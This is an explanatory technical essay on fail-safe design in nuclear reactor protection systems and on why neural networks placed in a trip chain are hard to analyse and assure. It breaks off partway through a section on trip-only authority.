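# Fail-safe design for neural networks in nuclear plant safety systems

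## How nuclear protection systems are made to fail safely

A nuclear reactor's protection system consists of the sensors, logic and actuators that automatically shut the reactor down, or start safety equipment, when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Engineers call the rapid automatic shutdown a trip (the older word is scram). They assume that parts of the system will break, and they arrange the parts so that the failures they can foresee leave the plant in a safe state. This is called fail-safe design. It requires the designer to list each component's failure modes, the distinct ways in which it can fail, such as a signal stuck high, and work out what state each one would leave the plant in.

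Artificial neural networks, software whose behaviour comes from training on data, fit poorly with that method, but they are still candidates for protection work. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), nuclear regulators from three countries list control and protection algorithms among the conceivable uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The three are the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC). They say that a failure in these uses could significantly affect safety, and that people may have no time to check the output before the plant acts on it. Which designs would keep a plant safe with a network in the protection chain depends on how the chain works without one.

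### From sensor to control rods

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it mostly liquid. The NRC training manual *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes the protection system of one such reactor, designed by the American manufacturer Combustion Engineering. The system keeps the reactor within three limits. The first two protect the metal cladding around the fuel by limiting the heat output per length of fuel rod and the approach to departure from nucleate boiling, the point at which steam blankets the fuel. The third limits coolant pressure to protect the vessel and pipes.

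Suppose the coolant pressure is rising. A transmitter converts the pressure into an electrical signal and sends it to a bistable, a comparator with only two output states. While the pressure is below the set point of 2,400 pounds per square inch (about 165 bar), the bistable keeps a group of relays energised. At the set point, its output drops to zero and the relays release. Their contacts open in the logic matrices, small networks of contacts that compare the system's four channels two at a time. If two channels have both reached the set point, current can no longer flow through the matrix they share, and the matrix relays release too. This cuts power to the control relays of the reactor trip breakers.

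Each breaker contains an undervoltage coil, an electromagnet that holds back a latch against stored mechanical energy. When the coil loses current, it releases the latch and the breaker opens. The breakers connect a pair of generators to the magnetic jacks that hold the control rods above the core. Once enough breakers have opened, the jacks lose power and release the rods, which drop into the core, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

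Other manufacturers use different parts but follow the same principle. In the Westinghouse design, two separate trains of logic each control one breaker, and opening either breaker drops the rods, according to Idaho National Laboratory's (INL) *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*. In Babcock & Wilcox plants, according to INL, the rods hang on lead screws; when power is lost, the nuts disengage and gravity inserts the rods.

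### De-energise-to-trip

Almost every link in this chain carries current while the plant runs normally, and stopping the current causes the trip. The NRC calls this arrangement "de-energize to actuate". Many faults therefore have the same electrical effect as a trip signal. If a wire between a bistable relay and its supply breaks, or a fuse blows, the channel behaves as though the pressure had reached the set point. If the protection system loses all its power, the undervoltage coils release and the reactor shuts down. Stored mechanical energy and gravity drive the last steps, and electrical faults cannot remove either.

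If a trip instead required current to flow, the same broken wire would disable the protection, and the fault could go unnoticed until a trip was needed. The breakers do include one device that works this way, a shunt trip coil that opens the breaker when energised, but it only duplicates the function of the undervoltage coil.

However, designers do not want every small electrical fault to stop the plant. The Combustion Engineering system draws on four separate 120-volt supplies. According to the NRC, if one supply fails, four of the eight trip breakers open. The other four still feed the rods, so the reactor keeps running, but a signal from any one of the three remaining channels would now be enough to trip it.

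De-energise-to-trip only protects against signals that disappear. If a pressure transmitter sticks at its normal reading, it keeps supplying the same current, so the relays stay energised while the real pressure rises. Engineers use more than one transmitter to guard against this kind of fault.

### Redundancy and voting

Redundancy means providing more channels than the task needs. NRC's manual explains step by step why four channels are used. With a single transmitter, one failure in the unsafe direction leaves the reactor without that trip. With two transmitters, either of which can trip the reactor, the protection survives one such failure, but a failure in the other direction causes a spurious (unnecessary) trip. Three channels with a two-out-of-three vote solve both problems, since a single faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. During testing, however, technicians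 put the tested channel into its tripped condition, and either of the other two can then trip the reactor on its own. With a fourth channel, they can take one out of service and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

The vote counts trips separately for each measured quantity. In an NRC example, a steam generator leaks steam into the containment building. Channel A trips on high containment pressure and channel C trips on low steam generator pressure, but the reactor does not shut down because the two trips are for different quantities. It shuts down when channel D also trips on low steam generator pressure.

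The usual measure of a protection function is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when needed. Voting among redundant channels can make this probability much lower than it is for a single channel. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1-in-100 chance of missing a real demand and a 1-in-100 chance of being falsely tripped at a given moment, and that the channels fail independently. A two-out-of-four system then misses a demand only if at least three channels miss it together, which has a probability of 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million.

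| Voting scheme | Chance of no trip when needed (pfd) | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Two out of three | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| Two out of four | about 1 in 250,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |

These schemes are based on the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single failure stop the system from performing its safety function. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes the design of a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor, applies the criterion strictly by requiring the function to survive a single failure even while one channel is out of service for testing. The document also includes a failure modes and effects analysis, the kind of list on which fail-safe design depends. The analysis concludes that the protection system keeps its safety functions through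 any single-point failure.

The multiplication in the table is only as accurate as its assumption that failures are independent, and designers work hard to make that assumption true. In the AP1000, each of the four divisions has its own power supply and is electrically isolated from the others. Combustion Engineering went further in separating protection from ordinary control, using different detectors for each so that a fault in the control equipment cannot also deprive the protection equipment of its measurements.

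### Common-cause failure, diversity and defence in depth

On 22 February 1983, and again three days later, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to trip automatically. Both times the protection logic sent its signal, but neither of the two trip breakers opened, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear in the undervoltage devices after improper maintenance. This is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant channels fail together for one shared reason. Redundancy did not help because both breakers had received the same improper maintenance. De-energise-to-trip can guarantee only that the coil loses its current, so it could not make the worn mechanism downstream respond.

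Even a small proportion of failures with a shared cause greatly reduces the benefit of voting. If, in the illustration above, one channel failure in twenty has a cause that makes all four channels fail at once, these shared failures alone contribute 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, to the probability of failure on demand, which was 1 in 250,000 without them. Adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would barely reduce the new figure.

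Designers guard against shared flaws through diversity, which means performing the same safety function in different ways so that one flaw does not defeat them all. After US rules began to require a second, independent means of shutdown, the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland added what NRC calls a diverse scram system. It has four pressure channels of its own and trips when at least two of them reach 2,450 pounds per square inch, slightly above the normal trip setting. It opens contactors at the output of the generators that feed the rods instead of using the trip breakers, so worn breakers like those at Salem would not affect it. A protection system can also monitor several different conditions. The AP1000 starts its emergency equipment on high pressure in the containment, low pressure in the coolant system or low pressure in the steam lines, so an accident that doesn't trigger one signal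 may still trigger another.

The risk assessment for Calvert Cliffs, which NRC summarises, shows how much safety depends on the reactor trip. Sequences in which the plant suffers a disturbance and the reactor fails to trip made up 33 per cent of the estimated frequency of core melt. The estimated risk rose by a factor of more than 11,000 when the protection system was assumed to have failed permanently. The assessment did not account for operators intervening, as they did at Salem, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

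The Salem operators' ability to step in is an example of defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. The ordinary controls keep the plant steady, and if they fail to, the automatic trip shuts down the reactor, with a diverse trip and the operators as backup. Emergency cooling limits the damage if the core overheats, and the containment building holds back any radioactive material that escapes. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect this approach to remain applicable to AI, so that safety would not depend wholly on any single element of an AI system.

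### The safe state depends on the function

The safe direction for a trip is clear, because a reactor with its rods inserted produces far less heat than one at full power. It still produces some heat because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay, releasing several per cent of the full-power heat immediately after a trip. Cooling systems must remove this heat for days, and they may have no state that is safe in every circumstance.

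Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi is the clearest case of a fail-safe response that was wrong for the actual fault. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, the reactor tripped as designed, and its isolation condensers, tanks of water that condense the reactor's steam and return it to the vessel, began to remove the decay heat. About 41 minutes later, the tsunami arrived and flooded the electrical equipment. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (National Research Council, 2014) explains that the condenser valves had fail-safe logic. If the logic circuit lost its direct-current supply, it would respond as if a pipe in the condenser system had broken and signal all four valves to close. This is the right response to a broken pipe because it stops coolant from escaping, but no pipe had broken, and closing the valves removed the reactor's cooling.

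The valves themselves needed power to move, so the outcome depended on the order in which the supplies failed. From the valve positions, the Council infers that the logic lost its supply first, while enough alternating current remained to drive the two valves inside the containment most of the way shut. Nobody could reach those valves to reopen them. With their instruments dead, the operators took about three hours to understand that the condenser was not working effectively. At Unit 2 next door, the valves of a different cooling system happened to be open when the power failed and stayed open, so that system ran for almost three days. Closing on loss of power was therefore the wrong rule for this reactor that afternoon. Keeping the valves in position worked at Unit 2, but it would have been the wrong rule there if the pipes had been leaking.

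Neither actuating nor doing nothing is a safe default for emergency depressurisation. After a serious leak, the AP1000 opens a sequence of valves that lower the coolant pressure so that water can flow in from a tank by gravity. Opening the same valves unnecessarily would itself cause a leak. The accident chapter of the *AP1000 Design Control Document* therefore analyses inadvertent operation of the depressurisation system as an accident, alongside broken pipes.

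Westinghouse's solution is a separate blocking device in each division, with hardware and software different from those that generate the depressurisation signal. The device holds the valves shut until the level falls in one of the tanks that supply make-up water early in an accident, which is independent evidence that coolant is being lost. A faulty block could prevent a depressurisation that the plant needs, so the designers gave each device two level sensors, either of which can clear the block, and gave the operators switches to clear it by hand. If the alternating current fails, the system waits until the batteries approach the end of their 24-hour capacity, then opens the valves while there is still power to do so.

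Even a spurious trip puts the plant through a rapid transient and requires cooling systems to operate afterward. In the Combustion Engineering design, the high-pressure trip signal also opens relief valves, so the same false high reading in two channels would shut the reactor down and let coolant out. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI tool that recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which leads to more spurious turbine trips, more reactor trips and more unnecessary demands on the safety systems. Björn Wahlström of Aalto University, in *Challenges in licensing safety automation* (2021), reports that Finnish requirements call for spurious actuation to be almost impossible, and considers this difficult to ensure with digital equipment. A designer who proposes to make a doubtful component safe by letting it trip the reactor without restriction has to account for these effects.

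### A neural network in the chain

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple curve to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. In the most common form of training, a program gives the network examples with known answers, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. No engineer writes the rule that connects input to output. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, the British safety consultancy Adelard concludes that the training data in effect provide the specification. After training, developers can fix the weights so that the function no longer changes, or they can let the network keep learning from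 plant data, in which case the function in service may come to differ from the one that was tested. Adelard notes that using a network that keeps learning would require showing that every possible change of behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

Research on neural networks in the nuclear industry goes back several decades. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cites monitoring equipment condition as a classic use. Using a neural network in a protection function is much more demanding.

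Consider the following arrangement, which is illustrative and not the design of any actual plant. A fixed network estimates the margin to departure from nucleate boiling. Under normal conditions small bubbles form on the fuel rods and carry heat off efficiently. If the heat flow becomes too great for the local pressure, temperature and flow of water, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, the film insulates the rod, and the cladding temperature jumps. Engineers express the margin as a ratio:

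margin = (heat flow at which the steam film would form) ÷ (actual heat flow)

The film forms when the ratio falls to 1, so the plant must stay comfortably above that value. No instrument measures the ratio directly, so existing systems infer it. For this purpose, the Combustion Engineering plants have a trip on low coolant pressure whose set point varies with conditions. In the illustrative design, the network estimates the ratio from reactor power and the coolant's pressure, temperature and flow. An ordinary comparator then trips the reactor if the estimate falls below a set point, say 1.3. Everything after the comparator is conventional de-energise-to-trip equipment.

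If the computer that runs the network loses power, its output vanishes, the relays release and the channel trips. Wahlström distinguishes two failure modes that digital controllers introduced: the software may stop responding, or it may produce erroneous signals. Engineers handle the first with a watchdog timer, a separate clock that the program must keep resetting. If the resets stop, the timer hands over to a standby unit. In a protection channel, the timer could just as well cut the current to the relays and so trip the channel.

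A watchdog does not protect against an erroneous signal. If the true ratio has fallen to 1.2 but the network returns 1.6, the computer is still running, the watchdog is still being reset, and every wire carries its proper current. A ratio of 1.6 is normal for a healthy reactor. It is above the set point, so the comparator keeps the relays energised. A broken input wire may have the same result, because a network given a flow reading of zero will still compute a number from it, and that number will not necessarily be low.

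A stuck transmitter also delivers a plausible wrong number. Protection systems have tolerated this for decades because four transmitters seldom stick at the same false value, so technicians who compare the channels can find the odd one out, and the vote overrides it in the meantime. Four copies of one fixed network, however, receive nearly the same measurements from the same core and apply the same weights to them, so they will tend to return the same 1.6, and the vote will be unanimous. Conventional assurance, as Adelard describes it, aims to show that a system will either function as specified or fail safe. The network in this example does neither, and engineers cannot wire each of its failures to a trip because they cannot list in advance the inputs that cause them.

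## Failure analysis: why a neural network's failures are hard to list

Engineers usually list a component's failures by failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), working up from the parts to the plant. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes four steps. The analyst sets the scope, identifies the ways each part can fail, and works out the causes and effects of each failure. Finally, the analyst rates each failure by the severity of its worst consequence, its likely frequency and the chance that somebody will notice it, and recommends action to address the risk. FMEA is the only method of failure mode analysis that US nuclear regulations and guidance require or endorse, according to the NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2014).

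The example table below covers one transmitter that feeds a high-pressure trip. A thin pipe called the sensing line connects the transmitter to the coolant.

| Failure mode | Typical cause | Effect on the channel | What protects the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Broken wire | Reads low and would miss a rise | Zero current is outside the normal range, so the channel can treat it as a fault and trip |
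| Stuck high | Electronic fault | Trips needlessly | The vote needs a second channel |
| Stuck at the normal reading | Blocked sensing line | Misses a rise | The other three channels, and comparison between channels |
| Reads slightly low | Ageing | Trips late | Regular calibration and a margin in the set point |
| Responds slowly | Partly blocked sensing line | Trips late | Response-time tests and an allowance in the accident analysis |

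The table is short because a transmitter is a simple device with a long service history. Analysts know from physics and maintenance records what makes it fail, so they can estimate how often each failure occurs. Every row also lists a remedy. In the first row, the remedy is to design the transmitter to produce some current even at the lowest pressure, so that nobody can mistake a broken wire for a low reading.

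### The same table for the boiling-margin network

The example network estimates the boiling margin from four measurements, in a channel that should trip when the ratio falls below 1.3.

| Failure mode | Cause | Conditions that bring it on | Effect on the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | Lost power or a crashed program | Any | The watchdog timer trips the channel |
| Ratio frozen | A software fault that resends an old value | Any | Misses a falling margin |
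| Ratio late | Overloaded computer | Heavy processing load | Trips late |
| Ratio too high | Something in the weights | Unknown | Trips late or not at all |
| Ratio too low | Something in the weights | Unknown | Trips needlessly |
| Ratio oscillates | Output too sensitive to noise on the inputs | Unknown | Trips erratically |

Missing, frozen or late outputs are failures that could appear in the analysis of any digital equipment. The other failures come from the trained function, and for these the analyst can write almost nothing under causes and conditions. Without those entries, the analyst has no basis for estimating how often the failures will occur and no obvious way to remedy them inside the network.

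An analyst who can't list a network's specific failures can use a general label instead. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) contains a simplified FMEA of a clinical process that includes a machine learning model. It lists hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input as causes of a faulty prediction. The paper reports that the model fitted smoothly into the analysis and that analysts could conservatively assume it lacked robustness. But the label "unstable model" doesn't explain how the model fails. A protection engineer who makes the same assumption has to rate a wrong ratio as likely and look outside the network for protection against it.

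### Why the causes stay unknown

Adelard, in its 2026 advice to ONR (which is not regulatory policy), explains why a neural network's failures are hard to list. A failure is a departure from what a component should do, so a complete list of failures requires a statement of what it should do for every input. Designers typically use AI for tasks where they have no such statement. They write a general requirement and let the training data supply the detail. If the data and the requirement disagree, perhaps because the low-flow examples came from a different fuel design, the designers may not notice.

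A reviewer of conventional trip software can find the line that compares the pressure with its set point and check it against the requirement, but no single weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. Reviewers therefore cannot find a mistake by inspecting the weights, or predict how a defective input will affect the output by following it through the network. Adelard considers it debatable whether a network can contain a "fault" in the usual sense, because nobody designed its behaviour piece by piece.

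Adelard next argues that a network can fail between tested points. Suppose the network gives the right ratio at 90 and 95 per cent flow. With a conventional formula, an engineer can usually argue that the answer at 92 per cent lies in between, but a network's output may jump to a false value and back. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard's earlier study for ONR, illustrates this with two defects that go undetected because they lie between test cases.

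This argument is strongest for images and other inputs with very many values, and weaker for a network with four inputs. If engineers divide each of the four inputs into 100 steps, a computer can run through all 100 million combinations. But a realistic estimate may also need the distribution of power in the core and the positions of the control rods. Ten inputs divided the same way have 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to run through.

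Even a known error is difficult to correct. Suppose a test shows that the network returns 1.6 instead of 1.2 at low flow and low pressure. The developers can add examples of those conditions and retrain, but retraining changes weights that also determine the network's output under other conditions. Adelard expects such changes to introduce new errors, and notes that reordering the training data can by itself significantly alter the resulting model. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concludes that developers cannot analyse the impact of retraining in fine detail, so they must revalidate the whole system each time. An FMEA is supposed to lead to corrective action, but each correction to a network may invalidate the other entries in the table.

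### Treating systematic failures as random

A fixed network returns the same ratio whenever it is given the same measurements, so if it is wrong once for those measurements, it is wrong every time. Engineers call such failures systematic, in contrast to the random failures of hardware that wears out. Conventional digital logic also fails systematically. The NRC explains that logic does not degrade as hardware does; the system fails when some combination of inputs and internal conditions triggers a fault that was already there.

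The usual defence against systematic failures is to find the faults and remove them. Adelard regards this as impossible in practice for a network, because nobody can precisely characterise the inputs that lead to failure. It is therefore more practical, in Adelard's view, to treat the failures as if they were random. The chance element then lies in the plant, since nobody knows which conditions the next demand will bring. Let F be the set of inputs for which the network misses a trip that the plant needs. Then:

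pfd = probability that the inputs during a demand fall within F

If the conditions that make a neural network fail account for one in every thousand demands, its probability of failure on demand is 1 in 1,000, even though nobody knows which conditions they are.

The resulting figure describes the network together with a particular mix of demands, so it changes if the mix changes, even when every weight stays the same. Engineers also cannot use it in the voting arithmetic for independent channels, because four copies of one network share the same F. If the copies receive the same measurements, the chance that all four miss the trip is still 1 in 1,000. Adelard adds that many established techniques for randomly failing components rely on tracing a system failure back to the failure of a part, which engineers cannot do here.

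### Listing effects at the output

Adelard's arguments show that engineers cannot expect to list every cause of a neural network's failures or every input that triggers one. Listing the effects of those failures at the network's output is a separate task, and engineers may be able to complete it.

NRC staff attempted a list of effects for digital safety systems in general. They interviewed experts, reviewed more than 150 documents and combined eleven existing sets of failure modes into one. The combined set has nine entries:

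- no output on demand
- output without a demand
- an incorrect value, including one that is too high, too low or stuck
- output at the wrong time
- output of the wrong duration
- intermittent output
- fluttering output
- interference with another system
- "Byzantine" behaviour, in which one part of a distributed system behaves arbitrarily and disrupts the rest

None of these entries depends on how the developers produced the software, so the set can also be used for a neural network. But the staff did not claim the set was complete, and some of the experts doubted that anyone could write a complete one for even a moderately complex digital system. The staff also examined six ways of applying the analysis to software itself and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them.

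Failures were hard to list before neural networks. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's safety standard, even argues that machine learning does not change failure analysis at all. Machine learning can have distinctive faults, for example in the training set or the arrangement of the units, but these can only produce an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of conventional software take the same form, so the study concludes that the existing recommendations apply. It seems right about the effects of faults but seems to give too little attention to their causes. When a conventional program returns a wrong value, engineers can usually trace it to particular instructions and repair them, but they generally cannot do this with a network.

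The list of effects for the boiling-margin network can be trusted because the output is a single number, which can only be missing, right, too high or too low. Frozen, late and oscillating outputs are patterns of these errors over time. After the comparator, a failure can affect the trip in only two ways, by preventing one that is needed or causing one that is not. The analyst can derive this list from the form of the output without knowing the weights. Adelard accepts a similar argument for AI with limited control, such as the operation of a single actuator. It says analysts may gain some confidence that their list of failure modes is complete, although predicting when each failure will occur remains hard. The argument would not work for a network that plans long sequences of valve movements, because there are far too many wrong sequences to list.

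The analysis must also extend beyond the network. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) calls for an FMEA that runs from the sensors through the algorithm to the outputs. In one of its cases, a camera system reads gauges for the operators. The system controls nothing directly, but if its reading freezes, the operators may act late or become confused.

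A list of effects lets designers decide in advance how the plant should respond to each one. They can also limit the network's output so that some effects cannot occur. But the list does not help anyone recognise a failure in progress, because an incorrect ratio can look normal.

### Kinds of cause in a nuclear plant

Even if engineers cannot list the inputs that trigger a network's failures, they can name the kinds of conditions in which it is likely to fail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes an analysis at this coarser level, in which analysts start with types of weakness in the trained model and ask what could cause them. They also work backwards from failures found during validation.

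Reactors spend nearly all their time in normal operation, so plant records contain few faults and transients, although safety often depends most on the protection function in these conditions. Training typically reduces the average error over all the examples, and a low average can hide large errors in a few cases. *Native Fortran Implementation of TensorFlow-Trained Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the difference with networks that predict critical heat flux, which is the heat flow at which efficient boiling breaks down and the numerator of the margin ratio. On test data, two networks had relative errors of 2.18 and 3.05 per cent, and in each case fewer than 3 per cent of the predictions were wrong by more than 10 per cent.

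Suppose the true margin is 1.2, so the channel should trip. If the network overestimates the critical heat flux by 2.18 per cent, the calculated margin is 1.23 and the channel trips. If it overestimates by 10 per cent, the calculated margin is 1.32, just above the set point, and the channel does not trip. Where the large errors occur therefore matters more than the average error. The test data covered dryout, in which the film of water on a heated wall evaporates, so the error figures do not carry over directly to departure from nucleate boiling, but the same arithmetic applies.

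Some accidents will also produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the network's training data. *Neural network calibration of moderator temperature coefficient measurements* used data from an actual reactor to estimate how the chain reaction responds to a change in coolant temperature. The networks were effective as long as their predictions stayed within the range of the training data. Developers can give rare events extra weight in training, as Adelard suggests for a leak detector, but they need examples of those events.

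Most of the examples will have to come from simulators, which can generate as many accidents as the developers want. But every simulator simplifies the plant. A simulator might treat the coolant as evenly mixed when it enters the core, while in the real plant a stopped pump leaves one side with less flow than the other. Engineers have some experience judging how much such simplifications affect a conventional calculation. Adelard notes that engineers have little understanding of how even small differences in training data affect a network, and therefore finds it hard to build confidence in one trained only on simulated data.

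The plant changes after the network is trained. Adelard calls it data drift when operating inputs move away from the training data, either because the plant's operation changes greatly or because a sensor slowly degrades. If a flow meter gradually starts to read 2 per cent high, the plant appears to have more cooling than it does. A conventional calculation would also overstate the margin, but engineers could use the formula to work out by how much. With a network, they can change the flow input and observe how the output changes, but the result holds only near the conditions they tried. Developers can make the network less sensitive to drift by training it on a wider range of data, but this makes it somewhat less accurate.

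Sensors can also fail together. If technicians calibrate the flow transmitters in all four channels against the same faulty instrument, all four will be wrong by a similar amount, and comparing the channels will not reveal the error. Conventional channels have this weakness too. A network has the further problem that the false flow and the true readings of power, pressure and temperature may form a physically impossible combination, which is therefore absent from the training data. Adelard warns that unexpected behaviour is more likely when other components have failed.

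Shared training data can link the failures of networks that look independent. Al Rashdan and colleagues observe that developers cannot always determine how far open-source datasets overlap, which casts doubt on claims that their models are diverse. Two companies that train boiling-margin networks on the same published measurements could likewise produce networks with the same gaps.

Finally, somebody may choose the inputs deliberately. Adelard's 2021 study describes a T-shirt that can keep an image recognition system from detecting its wearer. Al Rashdan and colleagues consider an automated fire watch, and want developers to ensure that false images, whether noisy or maliciously altered, cannot make it miss a fire. A boiling-margin network gives an attacker fewer inputs to alter, since it takes in four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. An attacker who can alter plant measurements could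 also defeat a conventional trip by holding the pressure reading steady. But manipulation is a special problem when the network's failures are treated as random. A figure of 1 in 1,000 is valid only if chance selects the conditions, and an attacker who has found one input in F can use it every time.

### The specification objection

Adelard also raises a more basic objection. If engineers could state the correct output for every possible input, they could probably program it directly and would not need AI. Without such a statement, they cannot say in every case what counts as a failure. Taken to its limit, the objection implies that a network in a protection system is either unnecessary or impossible to assure.

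The boiling-margin network can be given a precise specification, because engineers can calculate the margin with a subchannel code. This is a program that divides the water between the fuel rods into parallel channels and solves equations for the flow of mass, momentum and energy in each. Such a code gives a definite answer for every input within its range, but a detailed one may run too slowly for a protection system. Developers can instead run it in advance for a large number of conditions, including accidents that no plant has experienced, and train a network to reproduce the results. Several research groups have built margin estimators this way. The specification could be, for example, that the network's ratio must never exceed the code's ratio by more than 0.02. A computer can then check as many cases as time allows, without a person having to judge the right answer.

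This reply shows that a useful network can have a specification, and it partly addresses the shortage of accident data. But the weights are just as hard to interpret, and a correction can still change the output across all inputs. Checking many cases also leaves others unchecked.

The code may be wrong as well. The error in the network's estimate has two parts:

network − reality = (network − code) + (code − reality)

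The specification limits only the difference between the network and the code, so a network can meet it and still reproduce the code's errors. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) reports that there is no general agreement on the mechanism that triggers departure from nucleate boiling, and that most non-proprietary measurements come from round tubes, whereas a reactor core contains bundles of rods. Conventional protection based on the same code has the same uncertainty, and engineers allow for it when they choose the set point. With a network, they must also allow for the error in its approximation of the code. The specification also does not protect against false measurements. If a flow reading were false, the code would calculate a false margin, and a network that returned the same margin would meet the specification.

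A defender of the objection could also answer that ordinary software can store the slow code's results in a table and interpolate between them. Engineers already use lookup tables for critical heat flux. With 20 values for each of four inputs, the table has 160,000 entries. Simple linear interpolation always gives a value within the range of the surrounding entries, so the output cannot jump unexpectedly between them. A designer would therefore need a good reason to prefer a network for a function with four inputs. With ten inputs, the table would need about ten trillion entries, which makes a network much more attractive. But nobody could check the network on a grid that fine either, so its failures become harder to find as the reason for using it becomes stronger.

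## Design analysis: limiting what the network can do

Nobody can list every input that makes the boiling-margin network return a false ratio, but its designers can limit the harm a false ratio can do. For example, they might wire the network so that it can start a trip but cannot stop one. Whether such a design is good enough depends on the safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a plant or system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Adelard thinks engineers are very unlikely to build enough confidence in an AI component by itself, so it expects safety cases to deal mainly with the system around it.

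### Three claims a safety case can make

According to Adelard, a safety case can claim that the plant tolerates any failure of the AI, that other components stop the failure from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. One safety case may use all three for different hazards.

To claim tolerance, the designers must know every output the AI could produce and show that each is harmless while the rest of the plant operates normally. Nothing in the system checks whether the output is right. The outputs must be limited by something other than training, such as a cap in ordinary software or a mechanical stop on a valve. Even then the argument is incomplete. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. British practice requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the designers must also show that the AI is preferable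 to a conventional component.

The tolerance claim fails if the boiling-margin network is the plant's only protection against a low margin. The comparator converts the network's number to either "trip" or "no trip", and "no trip" is dangerous in an accident regardless of any limit on the number.

The claim that other components prevent the harm needs a different proof. These components might be a separate trip system or a runtime monitor, which checks the network during operation and can overrule it. The proof must show that they act in time, that they work in the conditions that make the network fail, and that no shared cause can disable both them and the network.

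Showing that an AI removes more risk than it adds requires estimating both. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give a favourable example, an AI system that takes over hazardous work in a glove box (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material). Workers receive a lower dose, and the risk that the AI damages the containment may be negligible in comparison. The balance is much less favourable for a reactor trip, because the network would only somewhat improve the trip in a rare accident and could fail to trip the reactor at all. Comparing this benefit with the possible harm requires the network's probability of failure, and the three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify it for an AI component within a system.

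### Hard limits on the output

A useful limit has to constrain the network's output using something the designers already trust. A fixed plausible range, say 0.5 to 4, would reject absurd ratios but not the false 1.6 that worried the designers, because 1.6 is an ordinary value.

Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, describe hybrid models whose structure lends itself to this. A conventional method, such as a lookup table, first predicts the critical heat flux. A network then adds a correction, which its developers have fitted to the differences between the table and real measurements. On tube measurements held back from training, the table had a mean error of 20.0 per cent and the best hybrid 8.3 per cent. A protection designer could take the same structure and clip the correction with a few lines of conventional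 logic:

ratio used = conventional ratio + correction, where the correction must lie between −0.05 and +0.05

Suppose the true ratio is 1.20, the conventional calculation gives 1.21, and the network returns an incorrect correction of +0.40. Without the limit, the comparator would receive 1.61 and the plant would keep running. The limit reduces the correction to +0.05, so the comparator receives 1.26, which is below the set point of 1.30, and the channel trips. The channel always trips by the time the conventional ratio has fallen to 1.25, however wrong the network is. The safety claim is therefore that a conventional trip at 1.25 would protect the fuel in every accident, and analysts can examine that claim without knowing the network's weights.

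The limit can still fail. If the flow transmitters read high, the conventional ratio is also wrong, and the limit keeps the network's output close to that wrong value. If the limiter runs on the same computer as the network, one software fault could disable both.

The limit also reduces the network's benefit. An error of 20 per cent on a ratio of 1.3 is about 0.26, so a correction of at most 0.05 can remove only about a fifth of it. A wider limit would allow larger corrections, but analysts would then have to show that a conventional trip at an even lower ratio is safe.

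When the network moves equipment, a mechanical stop can limit how far the equipment travels. For example, a network might regulate coolant pressure by opening a spray valve, which condenses steam and lowers the pressure. Lower pressure reduces the margin to boiling. A stop that keeps the valve from opening more than halfway limits how fast the pressure can fall, whatever the network commands and whatever state its computer is in. The designers then have to show that the existing low-pressure trip protects the reactor if the valve sticks open at the stop.

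### Safe values in unsafe combinations

Adelard requires designers who use output limits to show that every combination of values within those limits is safe. Suppose a network may raise reactor power by up to 3 per cent and lower the coolant pressure by a similar amount. The safety margin, expressed as a ratio, is normally 1.38 and must stay above 1.30. Either change alone lowers the ratio to 1.33, so both limits would pass if they were checked separately. Both changes together lower it to 1.28, which is below the minimum.

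Ten adjustable quantities have 1,024 combinations of upper and lower limits, which a computer can easily check. But the worst case lies at one of these combinations only if the margin changes steadily between the limits, so the analysts must also establish that it does.

The speed of a network's commands matters as well as their values. A reactor can run steadily with its control rods at many different heights, but if a network withdraws the rods from one acceptable height to another within a few seconds, the power may climb sharply and damage the fuel before the plant settles. A valve that swings back and forth can wear out even if every position is acceptable. Conventional logic can cap the rate of change as well as the value, but a rate cap also slows the network's correct responses.

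### Trip-only authority

The designers could instead leave every conventional trip in place and add the network beside them. Under trip-only authority, the network can cause a trip but can never prevent or delay one:

trip = conventional trip OR network trip

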